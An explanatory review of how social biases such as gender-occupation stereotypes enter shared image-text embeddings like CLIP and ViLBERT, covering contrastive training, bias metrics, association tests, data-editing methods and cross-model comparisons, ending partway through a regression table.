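# Debiasing Image Datasets to Debias Shared Vision-Language Embeddings

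## Shared image-text embeddings and the ways to debias their training data

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an image or a text, so that similar things lie close together. Some models place images and texts in one shared embedding space, which lets software compare a photograph directly with a sentence. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP and its successors classify photographs, run image searches and serve as parts of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. They learn from very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, and they also learn the social stereotypes in that data. Such a model may place the word "nurse" nearer to pictures of women than to pictures of men doing the same job.

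One response is post-hoc debiasing, which changes a trained model's embeddings or prompts but not its training data. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the directions in the embedding space that a simple classifier can use to predict a person's gender, race or age. The other response is to change the images and captions before training. In *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020) found heavy bias in the images and captions of two existing datasets, COCO and Conceptual Captions. How much editing the data can reduce bias in the embeddings depends on how training turns image-caption pairs into distances in the embedding space.

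### How a CLIP-style model learns

A CLIP-style model has two neural network encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector with the same number of dimensions for both encoders (512 in one common version), and scales it to length 1 so that every embedding lies on the surface of a sphere. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

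Training proceeds in batches. From N image-caption pairs the encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors, and the program computes all N × N similarities between them. Only N of those belong to true pairs. Write *f* for the image encoder, *g* for the text encoder and *s*ᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity of image *i* and caption *j*. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is then

$$
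L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}+\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right],\qquad s_{ij}=f(x_i)\cdot g(y_j).
$$

The left-hand fraction compares an image's similarity to its own caption with its similarity to every caption in the batch, and the right-hand fraction does the same for a caption and the batch's images. Lowering the loss pulls true pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The learned temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss.

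SigLIP, a later family of models from Google, varies the recipe by treating every cell of the N × N grid as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the caption belongs to the image. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) used batches of about 32,000 pairs, which gives around a billion such questions per batch. In both versions of the recipe, the model learns only from which texts appear with which images, and nothing in training specifies what an engineer is or that gender is irrelevant to being one.

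The same similarities can be used for other tasks without further training. In zero-shot classification, the user writes one sentence per category ("a photo of a nurse", "a photo of a doctor"), and the model picks the sentence whose embedding is closest to the image's. To get probabilities, it divides each similarity by the temperature and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to one. This can magnify small differences in similarity. With a temperature of 0.01, similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 become probabilities of 88% and 12%. In image search, the user types one sentence, and the system ranks a collection of images by their similarity to it.

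### How a skew in the pairs becomes a skew in the space

Suppose a collection has 1,000 captioned photographs, each of one person. Men appear in 700 and women in 300, and the captions identify 140 of the men and 15 of the women as engineers. "Men" and "women" here refer to perceived gender, which an observer or a classifier assigns from appearance. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled people in a large web dataset this way in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They stress that their race and ethnicity labels also rest on visual cues and may differ from how people identify themselves.

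For an idealised model there is an exact answer to what training makes of such a collection. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, restate a known result: the similarity (cosine divided by temperature) that minimises CLIP's loss equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of image *x* and text *y*,

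$$
\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.
$$

Pointwise mutual information compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. The result concerns single images, but applying it to whole groups shows the direction of the effect. Men who are engineers make up 14% of the collection. Men make up 70% and engineers 15.5%, so if gender and occupation were unrelated the figure would be 0.70 × 0.155, or about 10.9%. The pointwise mutual information of "man" and "engineer" is therefore about +0.25. Women who are engineers make up 1.5%, compared with an expected 4.65%, which gives a value of −1.13. The gap of 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, because men in this collection are four times as likely as women to be engineers. An encoder that fits the pairs well will tend to put "engineer" closer to pictures of men.

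The formula divides out how common each group is. If the same share of men and women were engineers, both values would be zero, whatever the number of women. So in the ideal case, a shortage of women does not by itself associate engineering with men.

Real models may not follow the theory exactly. Uesaka and colleagues point out that training may miss the optimum and that cosine similarity between single vectors cannot express every pattern of co-occurrence. A photograph also contains much besides gender, and a hard hat and blueprints may be enough to identify the occupation. The theory gives a reason to expect skew to pass from data to model, but it does not predict how much.

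### Representation bias and association bias

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, define two kinds of bias, and define each of them once for data and once for models. Representation bias in a dataset D is the largest distance between any group's actual share and a target share:

$$
\text{RB}_{\text{data}}=\max_{k}\left|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}_{D}[s_k]\right|.
$$

Here *s*ₖ is 1 if an example belongs to group *k* and 0 if not, and πₖ is the target. If the target is 50% men, the 1,000 photographs have a representation bias of |0.5 − 0.7| = 0.20, but if it is 70% men, they have none. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues deliberately leave the target open because the right one depends on the context.

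Association bias asks whether some label, such as an occupation, is more frequent inside a group than outside it:

$$
\text{AB}_{\text{data}}=\max_{k,r}\left|\mathbb{E}_{D}[y_r\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[y_r\mid s_k=0]\right|,
$$

where *y*ᵣ is 1 if label *r* applies. In the example, 20% of the men and 5% of the women are engineers, so the association bias is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

Association bias is a difference, not a ratio, so it can understate disparities in uncommon labels. If 2% of men and 0.1% of women were labeled astronauts, the association bias would be only 0.019, though men would be twenty times as likely to have the label. The gap in pointwise mutual information would be about 3.0, more than double the gap for engineers. A dataset can therefore meet a tight limit on association bias and still teach the model to associate a rare occupation mostly with one gender.

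The model versions replace counts with the model's own outputs:

$$
\text{RB}_{\text{model}}=\max_{k}\left|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}_{D}[f_k(x)]\right|,\qquad
\text{AB}_{\text{model}}=\max_{k,r}\left|\mathbb{E}_{D}[f_r(x)\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[f_r(x)\mid s_k=0]\right|.
$$

To measure representation bias, a tester can show the model pictures that contain no evidence of gender, with the captions "man" and "woman", and average the probability it gives each caption. Without evidence, the model should give both captions equal probability, so a model that gives "man" 0.6 on average has a representation bias of 0.10. To measure association bias, the tester averages the probability of "engineer" over photographs of men and over photographs of women, and takes the difference. The photographs need to be chosen carefully, because if more of the men than the women in the test set really are engineers, even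 a perfectly accurate model will show a gap.

Someone who edits a dataset controls the data quantities directly. Suppose they want both to be zero and may only remove images of men. They keep all 300 images of women, 15 of which show engineers, and remove 125 images of male engineers and 275 of other men. The remaining 600 images include 300 of men, 15 of which show engineers, so the dataset has neither kind of bias by these definitions. This removes 40% of the collection and 125 of its 155 images of engineers. Removing 400 images of men at random would not be enough, because about 60 of the remaining 300 would show engineers and the association bias would stay near 0.15.

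A model can still learn the link between a group and a concept indirectly when the counts are balanced. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of pilots. Even if the editor has removed the association between "pilot" and men, cockpits look like machinery, and machinery may still be associated with men elsewhere in the data. Machinery is then a proxy, a feature from which the model can infer a group or concept after the direct link has been removed. An editor can also balance the proxies they can think of.

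### Retrieval skew

Search needs its own measure, because users see only the top of a ranking. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, proposed one for LinkedIn's recruiting search, and researchers later carried it over to image retrieval. For a group *a* and the top K results,

$$
\text{Skew}_a@K=\ln\frac{\text{share of group } a \text{ in the top } K}{\text{expected share of group } a}.
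$$

Zero means the group appears as often as expected, a positive value means more often, and a negative value means less often. Half the expected share gives −0.69 and double gives +0.69. MaxSkew@K is the highest value across groups, so it measures the largest over-representation of any group.

Skew depends on the expected share used to calculate it. Suppose a search for "engineer" in the collection of 1,000 returns exactly the 140 men and 15 women who are engineers. Against an equal expected share, the skew is +0.59 for men and −1.64 for women. Against the collection's own 70:30 split, it is +0.25 and −1.13. These match the earlier pointwise mutual information values, since both measures compare a group's share among engineers with its share overall. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) uses the equal share and takes the maximum, while Zhao and colleagues use the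 dataset's share and take the largest absolute value. For this search, the first method gives 0.59 and the second gives 1.13, so their figures can't be compared directly.

The range of MaxSkew also depends on the number of groups. With equal expected shares, its maximum is ln 2 (0.69) for two groups and ln 7 (1.95) for seven. If a group is missing from the results, its skew is the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, so the tester has to adjust the formula.

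### What the skews do in use

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, distinguish representational harms, which entrench a stereotyped picture of a group, from allocational harms, which affect a group's access to resources and opportunities. A search for "doctor" that returns mostly men causes representational harm. It may also cause allocational harm if it changes recruiters' idea of who suits the job. In classification, a model that associates cars and tools with men can mislabel people who do not fit the pattern, and these errors are more serious when the categories include words like "criminal". The same bias is more visible in image generation. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues asked Google's Imagen for clip art of a manager talking to a secretary, it produced male managers with female secretaries.

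Some associations are legitimate. Berg and colleagues note that a search for 19th-century dockworkers ought to return mostly men, and a model that could no longer tell "mother" from "father" would be useless for captions. Their test applies to queries that should be neutral, such as "a good person". Deciding which queries should be neutral is a normative choice that can't be made with the formulas above.

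### Ways to edit the data

An editor can change which image-text pairs the model trains on, how much weight each pair gets, or what the pairs contain. The table shows what each edit could do to the 1,000 photographs.

| Edit | What changes | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Which pairs remain | 600 images, 15 engineers in each group |
| Repeating | How often the model sees a pair | Each female engineer appears about nine times, each other woman about twice |
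| Reweighting | How much a pair counts in the loss | Weights of about 9.3 and 2.0 on the same images, with no copies |
| Filtering | Which pairs pass an automatic score or rule | Depends on the rule; group shares may move either way |
| Altering people in images | The perceived group, with the rest of the picture ideally fixed | An altered twin for every image gives 2,000 images, with 155 engineers in each group |
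| Generating images | The supply of pictures | 400 new women, 125 of them engineers, match the 700 men |
| Rewriting captions | The text alone | "Woman engineer" becomes "engineer"; the pictures keep their 140 and 15 |

Dropping, repeating and reweighting examples are forms of rebalancing, and they work only with pictures that already exist. If a dataset has fifteen photographs of female engineers, repeating them adds no new ones, and if most come from the same stock-photo shoot, the model learns the details of that shoot. Reweighting also has a theoretical weakness, because a network large enough to fit every training example perfectly can do so whatever the weights are. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that web-scale training passes over billions of pairs only a few times, so weights may still matter there. They still dropped examples, using weights from their M4 balancing algorithm, because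 earlier work favoured that approach.

Altered and generated images can make up for a shortage of real ones. A counterfactual image changes a person's perceived group and is meant to keep everything else the same. *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023) uses such images to probe models and to reduce biases about combinations of traits, such as gender with physical characteristics. But an editing model that has learned stereotypes may change the clothes or the background along with the face, which introduces a new proxy for the group.

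Caption rewriting changes the text in image-text pairs. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) reports that CC12M's creators removed names or mentions of social groups from the captions of its 12 million web image-text pairs to limit the bias a model could learn. A model trained on these captions has fewer chances to connect the word "woman" with anything, but the people in the images are unchanged.

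### Curated and quality-filtered datasets

The size of a dataset determines which of these edits are practical. In a curated dataset, people choose and label the contents for a purpose. Examples are COCO, which has everyday scenes with crowd-written captions, and ImageNet, which has photographs sorted into object categories. Editors can inspect and correct these datasets by hand. CLIP's original training set had 400 million image-text pairs, and the WebLI collection behind SigLIP 2 has 10 billion images, which is too many to inspect by hand.

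Developers usually filter web data for quality. LAION-400M consists of image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its developers kept pairs whose text seemed relevant to the image and removed duplicates and low-quality entries. For other datasets, developers use a trained model to score how well each caption fits its image, then discard the pairs with low scores. These scores don't measure the balance of men and women, so 140 sharp, accurately captioned photographs of male engineers would all pass.

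The terms used in the literature obscure the difference between quality filtering and demographic balancing. Ghate and colleagues describe automatically filtered web datasets as "curated", while Girrbach and colleagues call web-scale training data, including LAION-400M, "uncurated". Demographic balancing is a separate, optional step that developers can add to quality filtering. Tschannen and colleagues included it for SigLIP 2, applying filters to WebLI that target both representation and association bias.

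## Association tests on trained embeddings and the proposal to edit images

Testing whether an edited dataset has produced a less biased model requires measuring the bias in the trained embeddings. Association tests do this by checking, for example, whether men's names are closer to career words than women's names are. Ross and colleagues extended these tests from text to images. They did not try to reduce bias, but suggested at the end of their paper that editing image datasets might reduce it.

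### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people sort words. Most people are faster at labelling flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than at doing the reverse. WEAT uses cosine similarity between embeddings in place of reaction times.

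The tester chooses four sets of words. Two contain targets, X and Y, such as men's names and women's names. The other two contain attributes, A and B, such as career words and family words. Write *m*(*w*, A) for the average cosine between a target word *w* and the words in A, and *m*(*w*, B) for the same average with B. For each target word, the tester computes how much closer it lies to A than to B:

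$$
s(w,A,B)=m(w,A)-m(w,B).
$$

Suppose a model gives these similarities for three men's names and three women's names.

| Name | Mean cosine with career words | Mean cosine with family words | s(w, A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Paul | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mike | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Amy | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Joan | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| Lisa | 0.26 | 0.34 | −0.08 |

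The test statistic is the sum for X minus the sum for Y, here 0.27 − (−0.09) = 0.36. The effect size *d* divides the difference between the two groups' means by the standard deviation of *s* over all the target words:

$$
d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\sigma_s}.
$$

The means are 0.09 and −0.03, and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so *d* is about 1.38. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and the maximum for this test is about 2.

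A permutation test then estimates how likely such a gap would be by chance. The tester takes all 20 ways to split the six names into two groups of three and counts the splits with a statistic of at least 0.36. There are two, the real split and the one that swaps Mike with Amy, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The effect is large by convention but not statistically significant, because three names per group are too few. With eight names per group, there are 12,870 splits, and the p-value can fall below 0.0001.

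Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used eight names per group to test GloVe, a set of word embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text. They found an effect size of 1.81 for men's and women's names with career and family words. The human version of the test had found 0.72, but the two figures are not comparable because the variation is between people in the human test and between words in WEAT.

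The effect size *d* measures how cleanly the two groups separate, so a model can score near 2 even when the gaps in cosine similarity are tiny, as long as they are consistent. If an edit to the training data halved every *s* in the table, the difference in means and the standard deviation would both halve, and *d* would stay at 1.38. Anyone comparing a model before and after an edit therefore needs the raw differences as well.

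### From words to sentences, and some warnings

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapts WEAT to models that embed whole sentences. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into bland templates such as "This is Katie" and runs the same calculation on the sentence embeddings. The paper also includes a test for the "angry Black woman" stereotype. It compares 15 names typical of white women and 15 typical of Black women with 18 adjectives, such as "loud" and "hostile", and 18 rough opposites, such as "calm".

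Associating men with mathematics and women with the arts is nearly the same stereotype as associating men with science and women with the arts, so a model should score similarly on both. But for BERT, a language model from Google, the sentence versions of these tests gave p-values of 0.00001 and 0.14. May and colleagues concluded that the words in each set may not form one coherent concept for the model, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for newer encoders. They also warned that the test can detect bias but cannot show that a model has none.

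High WEAT scores also need careful interpretation. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

### Adding pictures to the test

Ross and colleagues first applied the test to two models, described in *ViLBERT* (2019) and *VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019). Each model takes a picture and a sentence together and mixes information from the two, so its embedding of the word "lawyer" depends on the accompanying picture. VisualBERT processes words and image regions in one network, while ViLBERT has separate streams for text and images that exchange information at certain layers. The "shared embeddings" in the proposal are these mixed representations, whereas CLIP encodes images and texts separately into a common space.

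Adding images increases the number of possible comparisons between embeddings. Ross and colleagues illustrate this with the words "man", "woman", "lawyer" and "teacher". A text-only model has one embedding for each word. A model that also receives images can have twelve, because it can embed "man" or "woman" with an image of either gender, and "lawyer" or "teacher" with an image of a male lawyer, female lawyer, male teacher or female teacher. Ross and colleagues chose three of the many possible tests and named them Grounded-WEAT for words and Grounded-SEAT for sentences. "Grounded" means that the model links language to something outside language, in this case images.

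Let X be men and Y women, and let A be "lawyer" and B "teacher". Write *T*(X, men) for the total of *s* over the words in X when "lawyer" and "teacher" come with pictures of men in those jobs, *T*(X, women) when they come with pictures of women, and *T*(X, all) when they come with both. *T*(Y, …) is the same total for the words in Y. To see whether the embeddings are biased at all, Ross and colleagues pool all the pictures:

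$$
S_1=T(X,\text{all})-T(Y,\text{all}).
$$

To see whether visual evidence against a stereotype removes it, they compare "man" only with pictures of men in both jobs, and "woman" only with pictures of women in both jobs:

$$
S_2=T(X,\text{men})-T(Y,\text{women}).
$$

If the association depended only on the job shown in the picture, a woman working as a lawyer would be as close to "lawyer" as a man working as one, and the score would be zero. However, only half of these pictures, those of female lawyers and male teachers, contradict the stereotype, and the rest fit it.

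The last formula measures how much vision contributes. It records how far each group's total moves when the pictures switch from one gender to the other, and averages the two movements:

$$
S_3=\frac{|T(X,\text{men})-T(X,\text{women})|+|T(Y,\text{women})-T(Y,\text{men})|}{2}.
$$

They convert each statistic into an effect size, as in WEAT, and test significance with the permutation test of May and colleagues. They do this for embeddings of single words, whole sentences, and words in the context of a sentence.

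### The shortage of pictures

These tests need equal numbers of pictures of every group with every attribute. Ross and colleagues first looked for them by searching for the test words in the captions of the models' training datasets, which were COCO for VisualBERT and Conceptual Captions for ViLBERT. The datasets had suitable pictures for only two of the thirteen tests, both about gender, one on career and family and the other on occupations. COCO yielded 254 and 229 pictures for these tests, and Conceptual Captions 203 and 171. Neither dataset could supply the pictures for the tests about race or the angry Black woman test.

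Ross and colleagues blame a lack of gender and racial diversity in the datasets. Their method probably made the shortage look somewhat worse, because they searched only the validation splits, which developers set aside for checking a model. A caption search also misses any picture of a Black woman whose caption says only "a woman". Still, an editor rebalancing these datasets by caption would miss the same pictures.

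Ross and colleagues filled the gap with top-ranked results from Google Images, which covered all thirteen tests and included 760 pictures for the angry Black woman stereotype. The whole collection has 10,228 images. The images are labeled by search keyword, so the labels record perceived gender and race, and Ross and colleagues expect preconceptions about identity to affect their accuracy. The pictures also come from a different source than the training data, and the published paper is inconsistent about how much that matters. It describes the difference in bias between the two sources as small in one passage, but concludes in another that moving to new images amplifies bias.

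### Effect sizes in the two versions

Ross and colleagues published a revised version in June 2021 at NAACL, a conference on language processing. They added the models from *LXMERT* (2019) and *VL-BERT* (2019), and many of the results for the original models changed. The table gives ViLBERT's effect sizes in both versions, in the order word, sentence, word in context. A positive value means the association matches the stereotype.

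| Test and source of pictures | Comparison | 2020 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and career/family, Conceptual Captions | All pictures pooled | 1.01, 1.16, 0.75 | 0.94, 1.11, 0.80 |
| Gender and career/family, Conceptual Captions | Pictures match the target's gender | 1.12, 1.21, 0.64 | 0.95, 0.83, 0.58 |
| Gender and occupation, Conceptual Captions | All pictures pooled | 1.44, 1.12, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.73, 0.58 |
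| Gender and occupation, Conceptual Captions | Pictures match the target's gender | 1.94, 1.89, 1.95 | −0.52, −0.30, 1.96 |
| Gender and occupation, Google Images | Pictures match the target's gender | 1.77, 1.81, 1.64 | 0.05, 0.22, 1.46 |
| Angry Black woman, Google Images | Pictures match the target's race | 1.61, 1.55, 1.65 | −0.28, −0.53, 1.44 |

The evidence that ViLBERT has gender bias is fairly solid. With all pictures pooled, its scores in the table are all positive and at least medium-sized in both the 2020 and 2021 versions. VisualBERT's results are more mixed. Its pooled occupation scores were −0.07, −0.23 and 0.19 on COCO pictures in the 2020 version, and 0.02, 0.77 and 0.98 on Google's pictures in the 2021 version.

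The results on counter-evidence changed much more between 2020 and 2021. In 2020, ViLBERT's occupation scores on Conceptual Captions rose almost to the maximum when the pictures matched the target's gender, so the pictures did not help. In 2021, the word and sentence scores for the same comparison were negative, while the score for words in context stayed near 2. The angry Black woman results changed in the same way. The published text does not explain these changes.

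Ross and colleagues concluded both times that a model's learned biases mostly outweigh what the picture shows. They add that visual evidence helps a little, since fewer tests were significant when the pictures matched. Their summary of the Google Images results does not show this drop, as it lists 83 significant results across the four models with all pictures pooled and 84 with matching pictures, out of about 155 in each case. These counts still support the broader conclusion that pictures shown at test time do not reliably remove bias. The individual effect sizes are too unstable to show how much the pictures reduce it for a particular stereotype.

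### Does the bias come from language or from vision?

Their 2020 discussion of the third comparison contradicts itself. In the main text, they describe the results as generally not significant and infer that bias comes mostly from language, with little contribution from vision. In the caption of the table with those results, they say that vision plays a significant role.

ViLBERT's effect sizes don't show whether the main text or the caption is correct. For gender and occupation with Google's pictures, they were −0.25, 0.01 and 0.40, which fits the main text. With pictures from Conceptual Captions they were 1.89, 1.80 and 1.94, and for the angry Black woman stereotype they were 1.52, 1.44 and 1.14, which fits the caption. The negative values are also puzzling, since the formula for this comparison adds two absolute values and cannot go below zero. A lack of significant results would also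 be weak grounds for ruling vision out, since May and colleagues warn against treating such results on this kind of test as evidence that bias is absent.

For the 2021 version Ross and colleagues added a more direct test. They hid either the relevant words or the image regions containing people, and measured the bias that remained. VisualBERT had never trained with hidden image regions, so they left it out of the image half of the test. The table below counts significant results for the other three models on the Google pictures, out of 13 tests each. (Two columns in the published tables carry the label ViLBERT, and by its position the second is VL-BERT.)

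| Model | Significant with words hidden | Significant with people hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 1 | 6 |
| LXMERT | 8 | 8 |
| VL-BERT | 6 | 6 |

Bias that remains when the words are hidden must come through the image or the little that is left of the sentence. On this evidence, vision matters as much as language in LXMERT, while ViLBERT depends more on language. Ross and colleagues single out VL-BERT as the model that language dominates. Some of its effect sizes support this. On the test pairing racially typical names with pleasant and unpleasant words, it scored −0.01 with the words hidden and 0.95 with the people hidden. But VL-BERT had the same number of significant results in both conditions, which does not support the claim.

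On the career and family test, ViLBERT's sentence-level effect size was 0.98 with nothing hidden, 1.00 with the words hidden and 0.87 with the people hidden. Taken at face value, these scores mean that either language or vision alone was enough to maintain nearly all of the bias, even though the counts for this model favour language. If so, removing the bias from one source would leave most of it in place.

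The published conclusion changed accordingly, but only in part. The list of contributions now attributes bias to "a mixture of language and vision". Ross and colleagues also reran the original picture-switching comparison and reported average effect sizes of 0.42 for ViLBERT and 0.467 for VisualBERT, with 12% of tests significant. They call these effects large, though the usual convention puts them below medium, and they still conclude that language contributes more.

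### The proposal and what stands in its way

In one sentence at the end of the 2020 version, Ross and colleagues suggest that "artificially debiasing visual datasets" might help to debias shared embeddings. Before that sentence, they note that people become less prejudiced after seeing examples that contradict a stereotype. They also cite a 2019 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that balancing a dataset on one attribute is not enough to remove bias. The published version changes "debiasing" to "manipulating" and leaves the idea untested.

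Ross and colleagues' 2020 finding that language supplies most of the bias does not show that editing training images would achieve little. Their tests varied the images given to a trained model, whereas the proposal is to edit the images from which a model learns. A model could learn from thousands of photographs that engineers are men, store that link in how it processes the word "engineer", and then be unaffected by a single picture of a female engineer at test time. The bias would appear to come from language even though images had helped to create it. Only retraining on edited images could separate the two influences, and Ross and colleagues did not retrain any model.

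A more concrete obstacle is that ViLBERT's text stream and VisualBERT both started with the weights, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, of BERT, which had already been trained on a large collection of books and English Wikipedia. Li and colleagues then trained VisualBERT on about 100,000 COCO images with five captions each, usually in less than a day. Editing COCO can't change the text BERT learned from. Training on edited image-caption pairs could still overwrite some of what BERT had learned, but it would start from biased weights and have little data to work with. VL-BERT is even harder to debias this way, since *VL-BERT* reports that its training mixed Conceptual Captions with text-only batches from books and Wikipedia.

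ViLBERT learns from features that an object detector extracts from each image, not from raw pixels. The detector was trained on a different dataset, Visual Genome, so editing only Conceptual Captions would leave any stereotypes in the detector unchanged.

*LXMERT* is a useful comparison because its developers trained the language and cross-modal parts from random starting weights. They also tried starting from BERT. That version had a lower training loss for the first three passes through the data, after which the version without BERT caught up. On a task of judging whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs, final accuracy was 70.1% with BERT and 74.9% without it. The developers suggest that BERT can already predict hidden words well from the surrounding text, so it depends less on learning the connection with the image. This would help to explain why language counts for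 more than vision in ViLBERT and why the two are even in LXMERT, though VL-BERT's equal counts fit this explanation less well.

Weights inherited from BERT do not explain all of the bias. LXMERT has no weights from BERT, yet its pooled scores for gender and occupation on Google's pictures were 1.56, 1.32 and 0.52. It must have learned the bias from its own images, captions and questions, or received it through its object detector. May and colleagues also found little measurable bias in BERT. On names with career and family words, its effect sizes were 0.21 for words and 0.08 for sentences, compared with 1.04 and 0.98 for ViLBERT on the same theme with Google's pictures. The comparison is loose, since May and colleagues tested a larger BERT than the one inside ViLBERT, and low scores do not prove that BERT is unbiased. But the results are consistent with the explanation Ross and colleagues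 prefer, that training on small image datasets with little diversity adds bias. If they are right, editing those datasets could reduce bias more than their finding about language suggests.

### Why CLIP-style training is a better case for the proposal

The original CLIP largely avoids the problem of inherited text weights. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that CLIP's developers trained both encoders on their image-text pairs without starting from language-model or ImageNet weights. The text encoder therefore learned its associations with "engineer" from those pairs, and an editor with access to all of them could in principle edit the source of every such association.

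The models' training tasks also differ. ViLBERT and VisualBERT learn partly by filling in hidden words, so they can learn from captions alone that "he" often goes with "engineer". CLIP learns only by matching whole captions with images, so it has less opportunity to learn such biases from text alone.

Each training image is paired with a caption, so the text can partly restore a gender association that editing the image was meant to remove. Suppose an editor changes a photograph of a man into one of a woman, and the caption reads "a businessman at his desk". Unless the editor also rewrites the caption, the model learns from a false description, and the word "businessman" still indicates a man.

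CLIP-style models are also easier to test because each picture has its own embedding. The tester can put photographs of men and women directly into the sets X and Y and compare them with words, without needing twelve combinations. Ghate and colleagues later ran association tests of this kind on 131 released models.

Some CLIP-style models, however, start from pretrained encoders. To save time, the experiments in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) used an image encoder already trained on other pictures and, as the text encoder, DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Training then continued on Conceptual Captions, using as little as one graphics card. Testing an edited dataset takes the least computing power in small runs like these, but if an edit fails, the cause may be what DistilBERT had already learned. A fair test of the proposal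 would need to start both encoders from random weights, or at least include a comparison run that does.

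## Comparisons across released models

Comparing already released models takes much less compute than retraining a CLIP-style model from random weights on an edited dataset. Well over a hundred CLIP-style models have now been released, trained on different collections of image-text pairs. Most are available through OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reimplements CLIP and hosts trained versions of it. If models trained on one dataset are consistently more biased than models trained on another, the data may be the cause.

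The two largest comparisons seem to disagree about quality filtering. Ghate and colleagues found the most bias in models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, credit this kind of filtering with making models more robust to bias.

### Pleasantness associations in 131 models

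Ghate and colleagues ran 26 association tests on 131 models, spanning 26 datasets, 55 architectures and 102 million to 5 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns). Every test measured how strongly a model associated its targets with pleasantness. The targets were flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, European Americans and African Americans, women and men, and young and old people. The attributes were the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant items from collections that people had rated, such as the words "joyful" and "nightmare" or pictures of lakes and dead bodies. Targets and attributes could each be images or text, giving four combinations. None of the tests involved occupations, so they don't directly measure whether a model associates engineers with men.

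The tests produced 3,406 effect sizes, calculated with the WEAT formula. A positive value means that the first group in each pair is closer to pleasant items. For gender, the first group is women, because earlier research found that people associate women with more positive words. The average effect size was 1.34 for flowers and insects and 1.49 for instruments and weapons, but only 0.36 for gender, 0.25 for race and 0.01 for age. The age average combines opposite results, with older people closer to pleasant items in images and younger people closer in text.

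To separate the effect of the dataset from that of the model, Ghate and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression:

$$
\begin{aligned}
d_{ij}={}&\beta_0+\beta_1\log(\text{parameters})+\beta_2\,\text{architecture}+\beta_3\,\text{dataset}+\beta_4\log(\text{dataset size})\\
&+u_{0j}+u_{1j}\log(\text{parameters})+u_{2j}\log(\text{dataset size})+\varepsilon_{ij}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is one effect size, and *j* is one of 20 combinations of topic and modality, such as race tested with images only. The β terms are the same for every combination. The *u* terms let each combination have its own average and its own sensitivity to model and dataset size, which is necessary because tests about insects produce much larger effects than tests about race. The last term is the unexplained remainder. Ghate and colleagues grouped architectures and datasets into families because the regression did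 not converge when they entered each version separately.

Each dataset coefficient is the difference in effect size between that dataset and CC12M, the reference dataset. CC12M, which has edited captions, was chosen because it was expected to produce the least bias.

| Dataset family | Coefficient | 95% interval | Source of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 | Web pairs that a network trained for filtering scored highly |
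| CommonPool | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 | A large web pool and subsets of it |
| Merged-2B | 0.396 | 0.145 to 0.646 | LAION-2B combined with another web dataset |
| WebLI | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 | Google's multilingual web data |
| DataComp | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 | Filtered subsets of CommonPool |
| OpenAI | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 | Web pairs whose text matched a list of queries |
| LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 | Web pairs that the original CLIP scored as matching |
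| MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 | An open imitation of OpenAI's selection method |
| YFCC15M | 0.233 | 0.025 to 0.441 | Flickr photographs with English text |

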